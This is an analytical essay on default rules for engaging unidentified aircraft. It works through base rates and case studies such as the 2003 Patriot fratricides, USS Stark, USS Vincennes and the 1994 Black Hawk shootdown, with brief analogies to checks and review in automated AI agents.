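Commanders also issue a warning of how likely an attack is: white for improbable, yellow for probable and red for imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs advise that a change of warning should not automatically trigger any action, but that commanders should then consider whether to change the weapons control status. This is sensible, because a warning changes the estimated chance of meeting an enemy but not the harm a mistake would do.

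### The self-defence exception

Every status lets a crew defend itself. US doctrine gives commanders the right and the duty to protect their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force. *Hostile intent* is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that its commanders have designated. If there is time, the unit should try to calm the situation first, and it should use no more force than it needs to respond decisively.

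Self-defence also covers other US forces nearby. Whether it covers anybody else depends on the orders for the operation, and the U.S. Air Force cautions that it "may or may not extend to defense of others".

A crew can often see a hostile act, but it has to infer hostile intent. An unidentified aircraft flying straight at a battery may be attacking, or its pilot may be lost. The exception therefore leaves some of the decision to the crew, even on weapons hold, when the crew is most afraid.

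Training exercises suggest that fear affects these judgements. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, although their targets were closest and should have been easiest to recognise. These crews cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, so they have little time to decide. Gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, believing they were defending themselves against a missile.

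### Recognising a friend by its conduct

The Joint Chiefs divide identification into two kinds. *Positive identification* relies on an aircraft's characteristics, such as its appearance, its radio emissions or its coded reply. *Procedural identification* relies on its behaviour. Planners give friendly pilots routes, heights, headings and times to follow, and operators assume an aircraft keeping to them is friendly. If an aircraft breaks these rules and nobody has positively identified it, operators may assume it is hostile.

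A pilot with a broken transponder can therefore still show that the aircraft is friendly by flying the right route at the right height. Doctrine also tells planners to include procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves. Both give an honest party that has lost its credential a way to be accepted that an IFF check alone does not provide.

Planners also divide the airspace into zones with different rules. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes the usual arrangement in 1993. Missile batteries defended strips of airspace that were closed to all friendly aircraft, so a battery could treat anything inside a strip as hostile. Friendly aircraft crossed through undefended corridors, which planners had to move often because an enemy could find them by watching where those aircraft flew. Fighters handled the airspace outside the strips, and missile batteries did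 not routinely fire there.

The division became harder to maintain once the Army had Patriot, a missile that could reach most of the airspace fighters would use in Europe. Keeping missiles and fighters apart would have wasted much of Patriot's range, so the services began testing zones where the two could operate together. Such zones depend much more on identifying each aircraft. By 2017, doctrine allowed them only when commanders had high confidence in their picture of the air battle.

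Closing a zone to aircraft can also undo a cautious default. Under "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. If flying in the zone is enough to make an aircraft count as hostile, the crew may fire at any unidentified aircraft it finds there. The order then works almost like "weapons free", which lets a crew fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly.

Procedural identification can mistake an enemy that follows the rules for a friend, or a friend that strays from them for an enemy. Operators can still treat an aircraft as suspect when it behaves well, and the symbol standard uses the name "zombie" for a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognised traffic pattern. The Joint Chiefs treat procedural identification as the riskier method, to use when positive identification is unavailable. Their example is a mass attack by aircraft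 and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction. A commander might then accept a greater risk of hitting friends because a single missile that got through could do so much harm.

### When should the default change?

*Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts the defence of an aircraft carrier with the defence of a large area. A single attacker that gets through can disable a carrier with thousands of people and dozens of aircraft aboard, so during hostilities the Navy assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least not a threat. In NATO's plans to defend Europe, an intruder that passed one layer of defences would meet another, and most of its possible targets were spread out. Pilots defending the area therefore assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile.

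The break-even formula gives the same result. Suppose shooting down a friend does 1 unit of harm. If letting an enemy reach the carrier does 50, the defenders should fire when the chance that an aircraft is hostile exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If letting an enemy past one layer of an area defence does only 0.1, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. These numbers are invented, but two forces with the same evidence about the same aircraft could both be right to treat it differently if a missed enemy would do more harm to one than to the other.

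The default also determines which evidence is worth collecting. A carrier's defenders assume an unidentified aircraft is hostile, so they gain most from a reliable way to recognise friends, such as IFF. Pilots defending an area assume it may be friendly, so they need a way to recognise enemies. Similarly, when firms decide what to spend on security, those that refuse strangers by default gain most from better credentials, while those that accept them gain most from better fraud detection.

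The Office of Technology Assessment applied similar reasoning to the wars it expected after the Cold War. It argued that when the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft is likely to be friendly, so a failure to answer IFF will probably not justify firing. If 990 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly and 5% of those fail to answer, the aircraft that don't answer will include about 50 friendly ones and at most ten enemy ones. Such forces need positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile before they shoot, as weapons tight requires.

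This argument depends on picking the aircraft at random. Silence is stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile if it has also come from an enemy airfield or is diving at a ship. The argument also depends on control of the air. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) defines air superiority as enough control to operate "at a given time and place without prohibitive interference" from enemy aircraft and missiles. It warns that a force fighting an equally strong opponent may not have such control everywhere or all the time. The right default may therefore change from one week of a war to the next, or between places 100 miles apart.

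In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders set a very strict default by putting the Army's Patriot batteries on permanent weapons hold against aircraft, although the batteries could still fire at Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. In joint operations, the Air Force typically set Patriot's rules of engagement, and it wanted positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile before a battery fired. A battery could not obtain this evidence by itself and had to wait for information from higher headquarters, sent over data networks that a large battle could overload.

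According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, no ground fire hit a friendly aircraft as a result, despite numerous violations of the Army's air-defence areas. If the batteries had treated every aircraft in those areas as hostile, some of the violations could have ended in deaths. But Patriot also played "essentially no role in air defense operations". The United States could accept this because its fighters controlled the sky. An army without such fighters would have risked much greater losses to enemy aircraft for the same protection against friendly fire. There is also little evidence of how well Patriot crews could tell friends from enemies, since they rarely had to decide.

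Strict rules may have contributed to the loss of a US Navy jet elsewhere in the same war. Critics alleged that excessive identification requirements in the opening phase of the air war had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that it later shot down the jet. The Defense Department said it was uncertain but believed a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet. *Avoiding Fratricide* does not settle the dispute, but it says that, in general, making rules stricter beyond some point increases losses to the enemy by more than it reduces losses to friendly fire.

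## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they controlled the sky, and their Patriot batteries were not assigned to defend against aircraft. Within two weeks, the batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times, the soldiers believed they were dealing with a missile.

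### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts the missile strike at 23:48 on 22 March in the time the Royal Air Force (RAF) used for its records, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Accounts that date the loss to 22 March and those that date it to 23 March are therefore both correct.

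The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the crew's screen showed it coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

An RAF board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew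 about the failure.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked wider information about friendly flights. It also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder with no power could not have answered in any mode.

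The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. One criterion was a missing IFF reply, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder already met one of the criteria. The rules of engagement let the crew fire once a track met them all, and the board found those rules too weak to stop a friendly aircraft from being classed as a missile and attacked.

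The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. With a minute, the crew could have watched the track before deciding, but ten seconds would have left them almost no time to question the classification.

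U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence in the downing of a Tornado jet. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This conclusion reflects worse on the rules than a finding of negligence would have, because it implies that another crew could have followed them and also fired.

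### The F/A-18

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which is default-deny because the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, which is default-permit because the system fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody returned them to ready.

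On 2 April, two F/A-18s flying south after bombing Baghdad came near Karbala, where Patriot batteries had moved up to protect troops from a threatened chemical attack. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that an E-3 radar plane was tracking the jets as friendly. The Patriot system classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's. It then misidentified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending.

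The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order also removed the last barrier to firing. The system launched within seconds, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Commanders had added a default-deny step to a default-permit system, but an order to get ready cancelled that step. A review protects people only if approving an action is a separate step from preparing it. An AI agent's payment queue would have the same flaw if preparing a payment for review also released the money.

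Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on whether the launch was intended and on what Patriot misidentified as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, apparently on purpose. Hawley describes an unintended launch. He also says that radar interference had created a false track, and that the Patriot missile, which carries its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. In Central Command's and CNA's versions, Patriot misidentified the aircraft itself as a missile. In all three accounts, the system reported a ballistic missile when there was none.

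### How a wrong label got around the rule on aircraft

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in the article why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, and argued that a system that could not tell aircraft from missiles needed much stricter rules of engagement.

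A stricter rule on aircraft would not have helped, because Patriot already had one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains that the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. How much protection an object had therefore depended on its label:

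| Label | What the battery could do | What happened in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | It had no assigned role | The label would have protected both jets |
| Anti-radiation missile | Fire in self-defence | The Tornado got this label |
| Ballistic missile | Fire, as its main task | Patriot reported one where the F/A-18 was flying |

Both aircraft were misclassified as missiles, so the restrictive rule did not protect them. To save them, the Army would have had to set stricter criteria for labeling something a missile, or demand more evidence before firing at anything with that label.

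The same thing can happen to the furniture maker's purchasing agent. Suppose it refuses by default to change a supplier's bank details, but corrects typing errors in supplier records without asking. A message that presents a new account number as a typing correction then falls under the lenient rule. A fraudster, unlike the Tornado's crew, will deliberately choose whichever description gets the easiest treatment. The agent should therefore choose the rule based on what the change would do, which here is to send money to a new account, and not on what the sender calls it.

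In a third incident, on 24 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16, and the pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile site. The pilot had taken the radar lock as a sign of hostile intent, just as the battery crew had with the Tornado's descent.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

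About 60 Patriot fire units monitored the sky during the 30 days of the war. In that time, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier would have produced many false alarms.

Suppose Patriot flagged every real missile and misclassified one friendly sortie in 1,000. It would have produced 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so only 18% of flagged tracks (9/50) would have been hostile, even though the software classified 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly. The error rates in the table below are illustrative. The last column adds six Iraqi missiles that, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the batteries did not fire at because of where they were going to land.

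| Friendly sorties misclassified | False alarms | Chance a flagged track is hostile, with 9 missiles | With 15 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 0.4 | 96% | 97% |

Hawley's 18% figure is the share of US Patriot engagements in the war that were fratricides, two out of 11. The other 82% were against hostile tracks. The rate per sortie was much lower, at two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The software may have mislabelled friendly aircraft more often than that, because this count leaves out wrong labels that did not lead to a launch.

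Each sortie could also give many batteries repeated chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false alarms. Few classifiers are that accurate, which is a reason to add protection that does not depend on the classifier, such as the safe corridors the Board recommended for returning aircraft.

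The Board also wanted the encrypted IFF mode fixed. That mode had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in many training exercises, and the Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to repair it.

Whether an 18% chance justifies firing depends on how much harm a real missile would do. If an anti-radiation missile would do as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, then under the break-even formula the crew should fire only when the chance is above 50%. If a ballistic missile with a chemical warhead would do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and the crew should fire.

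The two labels also had different base rates. All nine missiles in the calculation were ballistic. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, so anything Patriot classified as an Iraqi one was something else. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known this a few days into the war, but the British board was right that the people who set the criteria should have started from what Iraq was likely to fire.

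Agreement between batteries made matters worse in the F/A-18 case. One battery reported a missile, the command centre accepted the track as a missile, and a second battery then detected it too. Central Command found that this made the operators "increasingly confident". Their confidence would have been justified if the two batteries' errors had been independent. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 for each battery, a second report would then raise the chance of a real missile from 18% to over 99%. But if both batteries are prone to the same errors because of shared software or interference, the chance stays near 18% after the second report.

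### Why crews trusted the software

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training did not focus on spotting false alarms. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach the crews' training or tactics. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills". Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

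Patriot's design encouraged *automation bias*, the unwarranted reliance on a machine's advice. Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, learned from one of its engineers that the engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A false alarm matters less in a nuclear war, and few friendly aircraft fly that high. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded air, and when it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began to use it against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, and its apparent success made the Army complacent.

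Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is hardly neutral. But the Defense Science Board and the British board also criticised how crews had learned to trust the system.

Telling operators to pay more attention would not have solved the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they get too little practice for the rare case when it is wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

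People also make these mistakes without software. CNA counts 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 fighting, or 17%, as fratricide. At Nasiriyah on 23 March, A-10 pilots were told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, then attacked a company of Marines at least eight times. US fire killed at least ten Marines. CNA therefore argues for human control well before the final decision to fire. In the F/A-18 case, planners could have set up return corridors, and the E-3 and the batteries could have shared the same air picture. The coalition already had the correct identification, but the operator had not been monitoring it.

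### What changed, and the problem of a heavy attack

The Defense Science Board recommended that air-defence systems share information better and that operators have more oversight and control of each battery. Hawley's team agreed that soldiers should make the final decision to fire, and called for more expert crews. British commanders asked for every aircraft to check its IFF with a ground controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning in every failure mode. Both measures are inexpensive and help an honest party discover that its credential has stopped working while it can still use another route.

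*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis on the Tornado case, adds requirements for a second way to identify aircraft when the main one fails and for enough operator control to stop an engagement after launch.

The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried out a larger command centre, because two people in a van could no longer manage the decisions alone. According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of these changes. By 2017, instructors were teaching operators to question the system's labels. But training was not much longer than before, and similar errors still appeared when tests departed from the script.

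A serious objection to more human review is that operators who must approve every shot may be overwhelmed if an enemy fires dozens of ballistic missiles at once, and some missiles will get through. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, and Hawley agrees. Patriot also did its main task well in 2003. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Critics had doubted early claims about Patriot's performance in 2003 because the Army had cut its count of successful 1991 intercepts from 45 to 24, and a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. But the Board's later judgement drew on data from other sensors that had observed the 2003 engagements.

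The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, so Hawley says the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". The permissive rule had led to three deaths. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the war does not show how much harm the strict rule would have done under attack.

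A heavy attack also raises the base rate of hostile tracks. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles while 50 friendly aircraft are flying, and the software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000. On average, it would flag 0.05 friendly aircraft, and over 99.9% of flagged tracks would be hostile. Automatic fire would then be reasonable, even though the same error rate made it dangerous in Iraq. This is a reason to change the default with the traffic, which was difficult with Patriot because its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing.

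The Defense Science Board expected later wars to be harder because crews would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time. If 100 missiles arrived during a campaign with 5,000 friendly sorties, the same software would produce five false alarms, and a flagged track would be hostile 95% of the time. Even if crews were right to fire at every flagged track, they would shoot at five friendly aircraft unless something other than the label, such as a safe corridor, kept those aircraft out of range.

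## What do other shootdowns, and an attack that was not stopped, show?

The Patriot crews of 2003 fired when they should not have. In 1987, an Iraqi jet launched two missiles at an American frigate whose crew had held fire. A year later, an American cruiser in the same waters shot down an airliner. Investigators reconstructed almost minute by minute what the crews of both ships knew, so we can ask what a different default would have changed.

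### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf. An Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 of the crew. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and both governments called the attack a case of mistaken identity.

Stark's crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi but did not know what its pilot intended. According to the investigation report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out, the crew heard another American ship repeatedly report by radio that the aircraft was Iraqi and was flying a "ship attack profile", the pattern Iraqi pilots followed when they attacked shipping.

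| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain hears about the jet and tells the officer running the control room to watch it closely |
| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to radio a standard warning, and the officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship from about 32 miles away, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile; the officer sees that it has turned, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
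| 21:08 | The jet fires its second missile, and the ship sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The officer had assumed the jet would fly past harmlessly, and his team was preparing to record details for a routine report. The technician who operated the ship's close-range gun had gone to the toilet. The second-in-command was sitting at the weapons console, and the officer who needed it had to ask him to get up. A lookout shouted that a missile was coming, but the warning reached only a phone operator in the control room, not the officer in charge, and Stark never fired a weapon.

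Stark's orders were not to blame for this. They gave a commander the right and duty to protect his ship, and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A briefer had told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. To reduce that danger, ships were supposed to identify themselves to unknown aircraft. The crew treated sending a radio message with the caution appropriate to firing a missile, though it was a much smaller act.

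Firing by default on any armed aircraft that came close might have saved the Stark. But Iraqi jets flew missions like this one regularly, including two that same morning, and American ships following that rule would have shot down pilots who were no threat to them. Warning every approaching military aircraft by default would have had almost no downside. The operator asked to send a warning while the jet was still outside the Exocet's nominal range of 38 nautical miles, about four minutes before it fired.

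An earlier warning might not have worked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, Iraqi officials said that the pilot understood English but heard neither of the ship's two warnings, and learned from the news the next day what he had hit. But he had launched a missile before either warning went out, so their account is poor evidence about whether an earlier one would have worked. American investigators did not get to question him.

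The pilot was also following a default, which was permissive. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed the ship was inside a zone Iran had declared closed, and concluded that it must be Iranian or helping Iran. The Pentagon was convinced that Stark was 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, while Iraq insisted that it was inside. If a pilot may fire on anything in a zone, a navigation error of a few miles can make a neutral ship a target.

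### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) quotes two conflicting orders. The rules of engagement were default-deny with an exception for self-defence. They required crews to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless it attacked or showed hostile intent. A separate order required crews to label all tracks that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner got that label as it crossed the coast. General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, later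 ordered a correction to the word "all".

Two mistakes then made the airliner look more threatening. An operator left his IFF equipment pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter, although it was sending the correct civilian code the whole time. Another operator later reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers recorded a steady climb. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this report on without checking the altitude on his console.

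The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He was directing the gun battle at the time, and one of his guns had jammed. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he let it come to about 10.

#### Why the airliner did not answer

The crew of the Vincennes sent five warnings on a military emergency frequency and four on the civilian one. The fleet briefed new arrivals that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so the crew could not infer anything from silence there. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with talking to two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The crew could not easily call the controllers,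 because each American ship in the Gulf had only one suitable radio, which was kept on the emergency frequency and could take over an hour to retune.

Under the standing orders, crews who got no answer to a warning were to try something else, such as locking a fire-control radar onto the aircraft. A fighter pilot would notice that, but airliners do not normally carry the equipment to detect it.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put more of the blame on Iran. The United States had told countries in the region that aircraft should listen on the emergency frequencies, and he called the failure to listen "significantly negligent". He also criticised Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

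#### How likely was an attack?

The officers dismissed much of the evidence that could have cleared the airliner because an attacker could also send a civilian code, hide in a civilian air corridor or fly with its radar off. But evidence that an attacker can imitate still counts if honest parties produce it more often than attackers do.

Six airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. Between 2 and 15 June, Iranian fighters had flown 25 patrols from there in pairs, or a little under two patrols a day. Counting each pair as one departure, about one departure in four was a fighter patrol. Suppose every airliner sends a civilian code and one fighter in four does too. Seeing the code then lowers the chance of a fighter from 25% to about 8%. The gun battle made a fighter more likely, since Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. If it multiplied the odds of a fighter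 by ten, the chance rises to about 45%. The chance of an attack would be lower still, because not every fighter would have been attacking.

Whether 45% is enough depends on the harm from each mistake. The attack on Stark killed 37 people, and the airliner carried 290. With those stakes, and if all lives count equally, firing is justified under the break-even formula only when the chance of an attack is above 290/327, or about 89%. If the attack would kill 290 sailors, the threshold falls to 50%. Rogers had no time to calculate this, and he did not know how many people were on the aircraft. But the people who wrote the order on Iranian tracks had months to consider how many of those tracks would be airliners.

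A second American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, its lack of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of his crew recognised it as a regular airline flight. Sides had an easier decision because the aircraft was not heading straight for it, but enough information to judge the aircraft correctly was available nearby.

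#### What a stricter rule would have changed

Crowe argued that the F-14 report made little difference. Without it, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gun battle until somebody proved otherwise, and "The proof never came." This is, in effect, a default-permit rule for firing.

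A default-deny rule might not have saved the airliner either. Crist described the mistaken F-14 report as a "positive, authoritative identification", which would have satisfied a rule that required only an identification. The rule would have protected the passengers only if it had also required a second, independent source, such as the recorded altitude. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

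Fogarty nevertheless found the decision prudent, given what Rogers had heard and how little time he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe told reporters Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. Another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report records that Central Command had censured one person over the incident, but the Secretary of Defense told it to withdraw the censure. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He did recommend that airliners climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, because ships' crews would be unlikely to mistake them for attackers at that altitude. This would let an honest pilot look harmless without having to hear or answer a warning.

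### Did the attack on Stark help cause the Vincennes shootdown?

The evidence that the Stark attack influenced Rogers's decision is fairly strong. After the attack, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Fogarty listed the attack among the main grounds for Rogers's decision and wrote that the memory of it was one of the human factors to consider. Captains also had a personal reason to remember it, because the Navy had reprimanded Stark's captain and weapons officer and both were leaving the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

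However, Rogers gave investigators 16 reasons for treating the aircraft as hostile, and the attack on Stark was not one of them. The new rules may also have changed less than they seem to. The sentence about not absorbing a first attack was already in Stark's orders, and the same standing order was still in force when Vincennes fired. A sea battle in April 1988 was a closer precedent, because an American ship fired on an Iranian fighter that kept approaching despite repeated warnings.

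American ships also operated under the revised rules for months without shooting down an airliner. In the 30 days before the Vincennes incident, they challenged 150 aircraft. Any explanation of the shootdown must therefore include not only the rules but also the gun battle, the false report that the plane was an F-14 and the false reports that it was descending. The attack on the Stark probably made Rogers more ready to fire, but nobody can say whether he would have held back without it.

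A better response to the attack on the Stark would have been to make warnings automatic and keep the weapons crewed, which would have fixed what went wrong on the frigate without making anyone quicker to fire. A firm that has just lost money to an impostor must likewise choose between repairing the check that failed and becoming more suspicious of everyone.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

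On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurdish population. The pilots had to identify an aircraft before firing, so the default was to hold fire, but they made two checks and both gave the wrong result.

The first was IFF. The helicopters gave no valid reply in an unencrypted mode because their crews were using the code for flights in Turkey, and nobody had told them to change it when they entered Iraq. In the encrypted mode, the lead fighter pilot briefly saw a friendly reply, then nothing. Air Force investigators could not determine why.

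The pilots then flew past for a closer look. The leader mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which looked something like a Hind's stubby wings. The leader asked the second pilot to confirm, and he answered "Tally two", which meant only that he saw two aircraft. The leader treated this as agreement.

The second check added little because its errors were not independent of the first check's, as with the two Patriot batteries that agreed about a false missile in 2003. A pilot who gets no reply to the radio check expects to see an enemy, and the second pilot had just heard his leader report one.

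The pilots also believed that no friendly aircraft could be there, because fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before anybody else entered it, but the Army helicopters routinely went in earlier. The crew of a radar plane coordinating the flights had tracked the helicopters as friendly that morning but did not warn the fighters. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them.

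The default was already strict, so tightening it would have done little. The pilots lacked an instruction to wait when waiting is safe. The helicopters were slow and were not attacking anyone. Rogers had minutes at most, but the F-15 pilots could have followed the helicopters for as long as their fuel lasted while somebody on the radar plane or at headquarters identified them.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

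On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, The Washington Times (2025) reported, a similar error to the Patriot software's in 2003. The jet was returning with other aircraft from operations against the Houthis in Yemen. It had been on a refuelling mission, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Both aviators survived.

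The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the ship had tagged the returning jets as unknown. Its IFF and the data link that shares information about friendly aircraft were faulty, and watchstanders in the control room did not know the IFF was down. The crew also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Almost five minutes went by without anyone giving an order to stop.

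A broken IFF system is more dangerous than none if the crew thinks it works. If 95% of friends normally reply and no enemies do, silence multiplies the odds of an enemy by 20, much as a missing credential raises suspicion when most honest parties hold one. When the ship's own equipment is down, no replies get through, so silence leaves the odds unchanged. A crew unaware of the fault will still treat the silence as strong evidence of an enemy.

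The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed did even more damage. A crew that has ruled out friendly aircraft has to conclude that every unknown track is hostile, whatever its screens show. Yet many of the aircraft near a carrier are its own jets returning to land.

Both errors were easy to detect. If an aircraft that the crew can see taking off from the carrier also fails to reply, the fault is probably in the ship's equipment. A radio call to the carrier would have established which jets were still out. A sensible rule would not count a failure to reply as evidence unless the equipment had recently recognised a known friendly aircraft. An AI agent that verifies signatures could test itself the same way, by regularly checking a signature it knows is valid.

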